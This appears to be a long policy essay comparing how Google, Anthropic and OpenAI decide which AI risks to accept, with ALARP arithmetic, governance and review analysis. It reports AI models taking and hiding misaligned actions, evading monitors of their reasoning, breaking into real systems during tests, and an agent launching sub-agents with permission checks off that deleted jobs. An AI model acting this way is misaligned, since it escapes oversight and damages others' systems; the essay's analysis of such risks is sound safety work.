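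The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set numerical limits for this rule in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies mainly between these limits. HSE also proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

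HSE has not set a number for gross disproportion. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it cites the factors it proposed to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under that proposal, costs could reach about 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high risks to the public.

AI developers could not simply copy HSE's limits for individuals. A 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death is a cautious ceiling for people living near a chemical plant, but if a widely used AI system exposed 8 billion people to that risk, it would be expected to kill 800,000 a year. Even a risk of 1 in a million would mean 8,000 deaths a year. HSE's limit for large accidents is a better model, though it was designed for single industrial sites.

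### Working through the monitoring example

The coding agent's expected harm is 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million a year. Monitoring would remove 90% of that, so it is worth $9 million a year. It costs $30 million, 3.3 times as much, so it fails a plain cost-benefit test.

Under ALARP, the company has to decide whether a cost 3.3 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. If the cut-off is 3, it can narrowly justify refusing to buy the monitoring. If the cut-off is 10, as HSE suggested for high risks to the public, it has to buy it. The answer also depends heavily on the 0.5% figure.

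| Chance of the outage per year | Harm prevented per year | Cost divided by harm prevented | Cost-benefit test | ALARP with a cut-off of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $90 million | 0.33 | Buy | Buy |
| 0.5% | $9 million | 3.3 | Refuse | Buy |
| 0.05% | $0.9 million | 33 | Refuse | Refuse |

The result of the cost-benefit test changes at a probability of about 1.7%, and that of this version of ALARP at about 0.17%. Few engineers could say with confidence whether a new AI risk is above or below either figure. A manager who wants to save $30 million only has to argue that the probability is 0.1% rather than 0.5%, which raises the ratio to about 17 without disputing the size of the harm or the quality of the monitoring.

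Teams can reduce this problem by using the whole range of estimates instead of the middle one. Suppose the engineers think that 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% are equally likely to be right. The average is 1.85%, so monitoring would prevent about $33 million of harm a year. Monitoring now passes even the cost-benefit test, which it failed under the middle estimate, because nearly all of the expected harm comes from the highest estimate. People can also abuse this method by adding an estimate high enough to justify almost any expense, so the highest estimate needs evidence just as much as the lowest does.

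The ratio also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a simpler monitor costs $5 million and removes 60% of the risk. It prevents $6 million of harm, so it passes every version of the test. Compared with that monitor, the full system costs an extra $25 million and prevents an extra $3 million of harm, a ratio of 8.3 instead of 3.3. A company that never looks for a cheap partial fix may wrongly conclude that it must choose between an expensive system and nothing.

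Developers usually know more about the cost of a safeguard than about the harm it prevents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It does not estimate how much harm the monitoring prevents, so nobody outside the company could calculate the ratio between the two.

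### Google's acceptance rules

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) starts from capability thresholds. A "critical capability level" is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm.

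If a model is below every threshold, Google accepts its risk outright for release and further development. The company reasons that such a model should not have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to these harms.

If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google has to be satisfied about two things:

- Deployment safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, have brought the residual risk to an acceptable level. Google considers how well they work, how widely it will release the model, what rival public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often similar events have happened and how bad they were.
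- The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are secure enough against theft. Google recommends a security level for each critical threshold.

Both requirements have exceptions. The deployment safeguards requirement applies only to releases outside Google, so Google may keep training a model that could help with weapons, or use it internally, without meeting that requirement. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough protection against misuse by its own staff. Google may also fall short of the recommended security level if it judges its protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It may publish the model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

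Google uses different rules for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It drops the capabilities of rival models from its listed considerations for deployment and adds the model's own tendencies. It also requires acceptable safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure. This makes sense because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company without any outside attacker.

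These rules are circular, because Google accepts a residual risk when safeguards have reduced it to "an acceptable level". The list of considerations doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Google also says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". This is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to ALARP, because it doesn't require Google to favour safety when the two are closely balanced.

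### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has no such commitment. Instead, Anthropic has to make several judgements in each Risk Report and explain them:

- how much absolute risk remains from each threat after its safeguards
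- how large the overall risk is
- whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from the whole industry. A company with a residual risk of 0.2% and a marginal risk of 0.05 percentage points would break this promise if it published only the marginal risk. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk while the industry's total risk is high, it has to explain how it compared itself with competitors.

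The policy's safety standard is a recommendation for the whole industry. A developer should make "a strong argument" that its models, whether used or stolen, will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it. For AI that can automate research, the company says it cannot guarantee any level of safety by acting alone.

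The policy therefore mainly requires Anthropic to explain its decisions. Outside a few cases that depend on competitors, Anthropic could report a serious chance of catastrophe, argue that the benefits are larger, and release the model without breaking the policy. Anthropic decides how to count those benefits and also earns money from the release, while many of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe aren't its customers. Still, a published argument about benefits gives critics much more to dispute than a bare statement that the risk is "acceptable".

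### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches a High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm. It reaches a Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

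OpenAI's staff first identify the plausible ways the harm could happen. They choose safeguards for each one, then choose a way to measure each safeguard and a pass mark. They collect the results in a Safeguards Report, together with the residual risk and any important limitations. The company's Safety Advisory Group then considers this report, the model's abilities, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

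Pass marks for individual safeguards are a good idea, because engineers can test a filter far more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no general pass mark. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI claimed to have strengthened its requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure but objects that the parts on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, which leaves the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance. The objection about the missing level of assurance seems right, even if the procedure improved.

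OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These figures define which harms count, but they don't set an acceptance limit. OpenAI doesn't say how likely such an incident may be before it refuses to release a model.

The governance framework adds two useful rules. OpenAI has to record why it considers a risk acceptable, including any foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. It also has to allow for safety margins, for example by treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

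OpenAI applied such a margin to its model Astra. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it began requiring monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 the company had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the extra monitoring by more than three weeks.

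### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

A search found no successor to the April 2025 Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026, although OpenAI had announced changes several times. When it published the governance framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level without an update.

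In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said it needed an approach beyond its current framework. In September it said it was developing a new framework for safety documentation during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. On November 30 the company proposed common rules for the industry. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor their systems well enough, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна, 2026). This is a proposal to other companies, so the 2025 wording remains the best guide to what OpenAI itself accepts.

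| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question once a model passes a threshold | Have safeguards made the residual risk acceptable? | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | Do safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm? |
| Role of rival models | One consideration for misuse | Allowed, with extra explanation | One consideration |
| Baseline for judging help with weapons | A world without generative AI | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |
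| Highest acceptable probability of harm | None given | None given | None given |

The baselines determine what counts as extra help. If developers measured a new model against last month's rival models, each model would look only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and perhaps none would ever cross a threshold. An old baseline prevents this. But Google and OpenAI also consider rival models when they judge the remaining risk, so a model dangerous enough to cross a threshold can still be approved, partly because rival models are dangerous too.

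### Safety cases

Some developers are trying out safety cases, structured arguments that can make these judgements easier to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties each case to a particular kind of deployment, so an argument for a small private trial would not cover a public launch. When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google requires a safety case to supplement its assessment of residual risk.

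The author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. For example, a developer might claim that attackers are very unlikely to get usable weapons instructions from its model. OpenAI's framework suggests three kinds of supporting claim:

- Attackers can't get past the model's refusals.
- Monitoring catches those who do before they cause too much harm.
- The people with access are unlikely to misuse it.

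Suppose tests show that 5% of determined attackers get past a model's refusals and that monitoring misses 10% of harmful conversations. If the two failures are independent, 0.5% of attackers succeed (0.05 × 0.10). But if the disguises that get past the refusals also get past the monitor, the figure could be as high as 5%. A good safety case states the assumption of independence so that a reviewer can ask for a test of both safeguards together.

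A safety case can't determine how much risk is acceptable. The reviewer still needs to know whether a remaining risk of, for example, 0.5% is low enough. If the developer has never set a limit, a well-argued case with plenty of good evidence may only make that omission harder to notice.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of ability. An aircraft engineer can test a wing until it breaks and expect the next wing of the same design to behave similarly, but an AI developer can infer less about a new model from the previous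 one.

Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and set up alerts that can pause a training run automatically. These measures would produce evidence for a safety case, but the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

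### Adding up accepted risks

A developer can accept many small risks and end up with a large one. Suppose it refuses any gap with more than a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, but accepts 40 gaps with a 0.1% chance each. If the gaps are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. Across five such companies, the chance would be about 18%.

Reviewing gaps one at a time also makes shared repairs look too expensive. Suppose each of the 40 gaps could cause a separate $2 billion loss, and one monitoring system would remove 90% of the risk from all of them for $30 million a year. For a single gap, the system would prevent 0.001 × $2 billion × 0.9 = $1.8 million of harm a year, so it would cost about 17 times the benefit. A manager reviewing each gap separately could reasonably reject the system every time, even though it would prevent $72 million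 of harm a year across all 40 gaps, more than twice its cost.

Safety gaps are seldom independent. One stolen password might expose several at once, which makes bad years rarer but worse. Two gaps that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. Calculating the total risk correctly requires knowing how the gaps interact, which a plain list of risk ratings doesn't show.

The developers' rules do little to address total risk. Google describes the safeguards needed to make a model's risk acceptable for each threshold, although it says reviewers should also consider safeguards as a whole. OpenAI judges safeguards against the severe harms in each risk category. Anthropic comes closest by requiring an overall risk assessment, but its policy gives no method for producing one.

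A similar problem arises when companies measure a model's risk against rival models. If five companies' models give attackers equally useful help, withdrawing any one would change almost nothing, because attackers would switch to another. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk near zero and accept it, even though the five together create the entire risk. Only a test of absolute risk, or a rule that applies to all five companies, would detect the problem.

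### Capability thresholds as a substitute for risk

Critics also object that a model's risk depends on more than its abilities. A very capable model with 200 vetted users and close monitoring may be safer than a slightly weaker one with 100 million anonymous users. If the weaker model is just below the threshold, its developer may accept the residual risk without estimating it.

The Hugging Face break-in gives this objection some support. The agents responsible ran on models that OpenAI had not designated Critical, its highest level, because Astra was the first model to receive that designation and it played no part in the incident. OpenAI also acknowledges that its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least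 as capable as its earlier model Sol.

Thresholds have practical advantages. A developer can test a model's abilities before release, when nobody knows how people will misuse it, and a threshold agreed in advance is harder to dismiss under deadline pressure. Developers also derive thresholds from specific scenarios of harm, so they aren't arbitrary. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical ones, to catch models that might reach a critical threshold before the next full assessment, and its new tracked levels cover some lesser harms. These are good reasons to use a threshold to decide which models need a closer look, but weaker reasons to approve every model below it, especially if the developer plans to give that model wide access to tools.

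### Why developers give no acceptable probability

Developers answer that the science doesn't yet allow precise limits. Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because methods for assessing AI risk are still developing. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It admits that this flexibility has a drawback, since one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

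This is a fair way to judge how large a risk is, but a poor way to decide how much risk a company is willing to impose on other people, which no experiment can settle. HSE's limits were also judgements about what society should tolerate. OpenAI has made half of such a judgement by choosing 50 deaths as the size of harm that counts under its governance framework. HSE also attached a probability to that number of deaths.

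A published limit could still do harm if it encouraged false precision. A developer could announce a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, report that its models meet it, and leave outsiders with no way to check. Publishing a range for each estimate, with evidence for both ends, would make this harder. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 per year and a developer estimated the risk at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, it would have to admit that it didn't know whether the risk was acceptable.

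## Who approves an accepted risk, and how the decision is checked and reopened

When a developer has no numerical limit, the decision to accept a risk depends heavily on who makes it. Suppose a product manager has promised her customers a new coding agent by June. In May, testers find that the agent sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, and fixing this would take three months. If she launches on time, she keeps her customers and her bonus. If something goes wrong, other people will probably suffer most of the harm, perhaps after she has moved to another job. She may honestly believe the risk is small, because she has spent a year hoping the product would be ready.

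A manager whose product launch depends on accepting a risk should not be the person who accepts it. She should still argue her case, since she knows best what a delay would do, but someone else should weigh it against the testers' findings. That person shouldn't be rewarded only for preventing accidents, or they will have a reason to refuse almost everything.

This separation is hard to achieve at the top of a company, because the CEO is responsible for every product and so always has a stake in the decision. Moving a decision from a product manager to the CEO removes the pressure of one team's deadline, but not the pressure to earn revenue and compete with other companies. A board, a trust or an outside body can be more independent, but its members usually know less about the system and have less time to study it.

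### Who decides at each developer

Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy, ordinarily decide whether to accept a risk. Subject-matter experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the two executives then approve it. They have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of an accepted risk afterwards, when the executives send them the decision, the report and the internal criticism. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

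The Responsible Scaling Officer also has an awkward mix of duties: proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, approving models under it, and receiving reports of violations. Anthropic partly compensates by letting staff report anonymously and send reports to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These channels do more for an employee who thinks somebody broke the rules than for one who thinks the CEO followed the rules but made a bad decision.

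Anthropic requires explicit approval from both the board and the Trust when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The extra scrutiny makes sense, because any company can argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. But the policy provides for this argument when Anthropic thinks the absolute risk from the whole industry is high. If the company rates its risks as low, the CEO and the officer can approve them without anyone else's consent, and they also approve the ratings. They have one more reason to prefer a low rating, since a higher one could mean they need the board's and the Trust's approval.

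At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to accept the remaining risk, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. The leaders get advice from people who are not launching the product, but the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. OpenAI could make this arrangement much easier to judge by publishing how often its leaders go against the group's advice.

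Google relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three that might approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, but did not specify which would handle which case. A council is harder to pressure than a single employee, and its members can come from outside the product team, but it is difficult to hold anyone responsible when any of three councils might have made the decision.

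In all three companies, the ordinary decision to accept a risk stays with people who work for the company that profits from the release.

### Anthropic's misalignment ratings in 2026

Anthropic has published enough for readers to follow one accepted risk through most of a year. The risk is that a model with extensive access inside an important organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model working at an AI developer might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic called this risk "sabotage" in February and later renamed it "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

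| Date in 2026 | Document | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Risk Report, focused on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Spring | Risk update for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June | System card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August | Risk Report | Low |
| September | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated four catastrophic risks. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that continuing to develop and release models passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because this kept the company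 in a position to do beneficial things.

The sabotage rating depended on the beliefs that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own and that it wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence that it had none. Anthropic also said it would consider this kind of harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with as little oversight as senior technical staff get. Publishing this condition is useful because readers can check later whether it has been met.

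In the spring update, Anthropic accepted somewhat more risk. It had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of the model had actively hidden what they were doing. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It also judged that errors in its own processes were tolerable for a model this capable, but would not be for more capable ones.

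This acceptance was conditional on a promise to do better "for stronger models," and that condition soon mattered. By August Anthropic was using an unreleased model it called Model 2. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not consider this jump comparable to the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The promise is hard to enforce unless someone decides in advance how much stronger a model has to be for it to apply.

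Outsiders can learn little from the risk labels, as the June rating shows. The summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. If each label had stood for a range of probabilities, a reader could have compared the ranges with the evidence and worked out which label was wrong.

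### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after the company and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. thezvi reads the claims in the August report as still implying a "very low" risk, and thinks Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less sure of those claims.

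Anthropic called its models' actions in the incidents misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given. Raising the rating is consistent with this view, because an incident that does little damage can still show that a company understands its models less well than it thought.

thezvi agrees with the new rating but finds several of the arguments for it weak. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, yet it discovered the intrusions only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through old records. He also thinks that its list of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe is useful but can't rule out other ways, since nobody chose the eight at random. A company that has prepared for eight dangers has learned less than it might think about the ninth.

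The August argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they can't plan and act well without leaving visible signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It updated its August argument and kept the rating at "low". That rating may be correct, but the assumption now looks less secure than it did a few weeks earlier.

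It is unclear what the higher rating changed in practice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. The decision not to release it may be unrelated to the rating, since a model built for internal work may make a poor product. Keeping the model internal also leaves the conflict of interest in place, because the people who approve the risk run the organisation whose researchers are waiting to use it.

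### METR's review of the automated research rating

In May 2026 outsiders published a detailed check of another February rating, the "very low" risk from automated research and development. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or, if the AI has dangerous goals, causes a catastrophe by itself. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the rating but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

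Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees had to choose this answer whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%, so the survey would have given its most reassuring result even if all 16 had put it at 45%.

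Five of the 16 employees first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company pressed them hard, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers could make the result less worrying but not more, because an employee who had carelessly ticked "unlikely" was not asked to reconsider.

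One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant error in how the company presented its evidence. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

METR also found gaps in the argument that a better survey would not have closed:

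- AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.
- Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other sciences without showing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument.
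- Employees may be poor judges of what AI does for their work. METR based this doubt on its own randomised trials with software developers.

METR agreed with the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the February report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had done so. Based on the February report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems to have been correct, but in February Anthropic had not given enough evidence for it. This did no harm with Opus 4.6, but if the company approved a much more capable model on similar evidence, it would be very dangerous to rely on months of public use to test the conclusion.

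METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, word the questions neutrally, report how much access each person had to the model, and offer an answer such as "under 1%" or let people give any percentage. It also suggested tracking signs of faster progress, such as spending on AI research and improvements in the efficiency of AI algorithms.

In the second version of its review, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscounted answer, so it drops one significant and one minor issue. METR (2026) had also written two versions of its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Publishing both versions is good practice because it lets readers see which criticisms a company answered by changing its text. By September, Anthropic's assessment of automated research included internal measures of acceleration, the trend in its models' capabilities and outside tests by METR.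 The findings from METR's tests were consistent with the company's rating of "low". This is a broader base of evidence than 16 employees, though METR's criticism may or may not have prompted the change.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. METR started work on March 6 and sent Anthropic both versions of the review on April 27, 52 days later. By then Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, but the review covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so even a thorough review can come too late to affect the decision that matters.

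### When Anthropic must seek an outside review

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a report only if the model it covers has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that the public cannot judge its conclusions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic (2026) gave it this power in April, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers. thezvi reports that the Trust did not request a review of the August report, and suggests that it should next time. The August report would have been a good candidate, since Anthropic's reduced confidence in its own assessment had just led it to raise a rating.

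If a compulsory review takes place, the policy sets stricter conditions than METR worked under. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers must have no close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. Reviewers may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to complete external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would make the reviews much more useful.

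Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. Because the review covers only procedure, a decision that the right people approved on time could pass even if the risk was far too high.

Employees may be better placed to object. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report unredacted, and they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. That is a reasonable security measure, but it means fewer people can notice a mistake.

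An outside body can also review several companies at once. With access to their private information, it can tell whether a risk that one company rates "very low" would be rated "low" at another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR wants the whole industry to adopt regular assessments of this kind for the risks from developers' internal use of AI.

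### What should reopen an accepted risk

Whoever accepts a risk does so because of certain facts, and should look again when those facts change. Suppose a developer launches the coding agent that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, because a monitor is supposed to shut it down when this happens. Any of these events should reopen the decision:

| Event | Example |
| --- | --- |
| New capability | The developer gives the agent a stronger model, or access to payment systems |
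| Incident | The agent ignores an instruction at a customer's office, even if nobody suffers any harm |
| Failed assumption | A test shows that the monitor misses a third of these cases |
| Expiry date | Six months have passed since the approval |

As written, Anthropic's policy covers new capabilities fairly well. Between Risk Reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both duties depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what is significant, and that judgement also determines when the 30 days start.

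What counts as a public release can be disputed. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic owed the public an analysis when it gave the model to its launch partners, whose software reaches most of the internet. Anthropic's policy did not define a public release, so the company could treat its later release to about 40 more organisations as the one that counted. The post argues that Anthropic still violated the policy under most plausible readings. A developer could avoid this dispute by tying the duty to a clearly defined event, such as the first day anyone outside the company can use the model.

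Incidents are harder to plan for, but Anthropic's August decision is a good example of how to respond to one. The Next Web reports that the company also retroactively raised its assessment of one risk in February from "very low" to "low", because it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with its models. The correction is useful because anyone who relied on the old rating now knows that it was too optimistic. Anthropic also said that the discovery made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely.

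A failed assumption can reopen a decision only if someone wrote the assumption down. OpenAI's governance framework requires this, and Anthropic's February report included some of its assumptions. For example, Anthropic said it would need more comprehensive Risk Reports if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Giving each assumption an owner and a test would be better still. If the agent's approval depends on the monitor, an engineer could test the monitor every month, and the approval could lapse if the monitor caught fewer than 95% of cases.

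Safeguards can also change without anyone deciding to take more risk. Anthropic promises to keep its practices consistent with those described in a Risk Report or to report any differences, generally in the next one. Since it publishes a report every three to six months, readers may not learn about a weakened safeguard until six months later. A faster internal rule would help, such as a one-week deadline for telling whoever approved the risk.

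The publication schedule also limits how long an accepted risk can go without review, because Anthropic has to reassess its risks in each report. But developers can change their deadlines. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial and the reason may have been good, but people who find a deadline inconvenient shouldn't be able to extend it alone. Anthropic now requires its board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

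Approval of a risk also needs to lapse automatically on its expiry date. Otherwise, a busy manager can extend it for years by doing nothing. For example, if the coding agent automatically loses its access to payment systems on June 30, the people who want it to keep that access have to test the monitor again and ask for a new approval.

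## Patches and procedural fixes, and what they leave open

Once someone decides a gap is too dangerous to accept, a small fix, such as a changed setting, a new rule or a single patch, is usually the cheapest response and often the right one. Suppose a shop's AI assistant shows one customer another customer's order. An engineer finds that the assistant saves its recent answers under the order date without the customer's name, so two people who ordered on the same day can get each other's answers. She changes one line of code and adds an automatic test that logs in as one invented customer, asks for another's order, and blocks the next release if the order appears.

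The small fix is enough here for three reasons:

- The engineer knows the cause.
- She can remove it in one place without changing how the rest of the assistant works.
- Her test will catch the fault if a colleague brings it back.

Suppose the same assistant sometimes promises refunds that the shop doesn't offer, and nobody knows why. The engineer can add a line to its instructions telling it not to. That may help a lot, but a model that passes 100 test questions can still fail the next one. The shop should probably add the line anyway. It should also record that it has accepted the remaining risk, because otherwise the ticket will show the problem as fixed.

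### The hierarchy of controls

Occupational safety has a standard ranking of fixes, called the hierarchy of controls. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health uses five levels, from most to least effective. The examples below apply them to a noisy factory and to a test in which an AI model practises breaking into computers.

| Level | Noisy factory | AI break-in test |
| --- | --- | --- |
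| Elimination | Stop using the machine | Don't run the test |
| Substitution | Buy a quieter machine | Test a less capable model |
| Engineering controls | Build a soundproof box around the machine | Run the test in a sandbox with no route to the internet |
| Administrative controls | Limit shifts and put up warning signs | Tell staff to check the sandbox and tell the model to stay inside it |
| Personal protective equipment | Give workers earmuffs | Rely on other companies' own defences |

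Rules and reminders rank low because someone has to follow them every time, whereas a soundproof box works even when everyone is tired or in a hurry. A careful employee who remembers to check the sandbox in 99% of tests will still skip about ten checks in every thousand.

Rules can also stay in place after the reason for them is gone. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused reading of the company's report, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee set to work on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitor was recording it. The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents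 from skipping the checks. These controls are a stronger fix than correcting the old instructions because they also work against future bad instructions.

A repair's rank in the hierarchy has little to do with how long it takes. An engineer can disconnect a sandbox from the internet in an afternoon, while training every employee to handle sandboxes carefully might take months and protect less. Managers with little time should therefore look for small changes that remove the hazard before they write new rules.

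### Anthropic's July 2026 incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, which an outside partner had built, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because the test environment was misconfigured. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for these tests.

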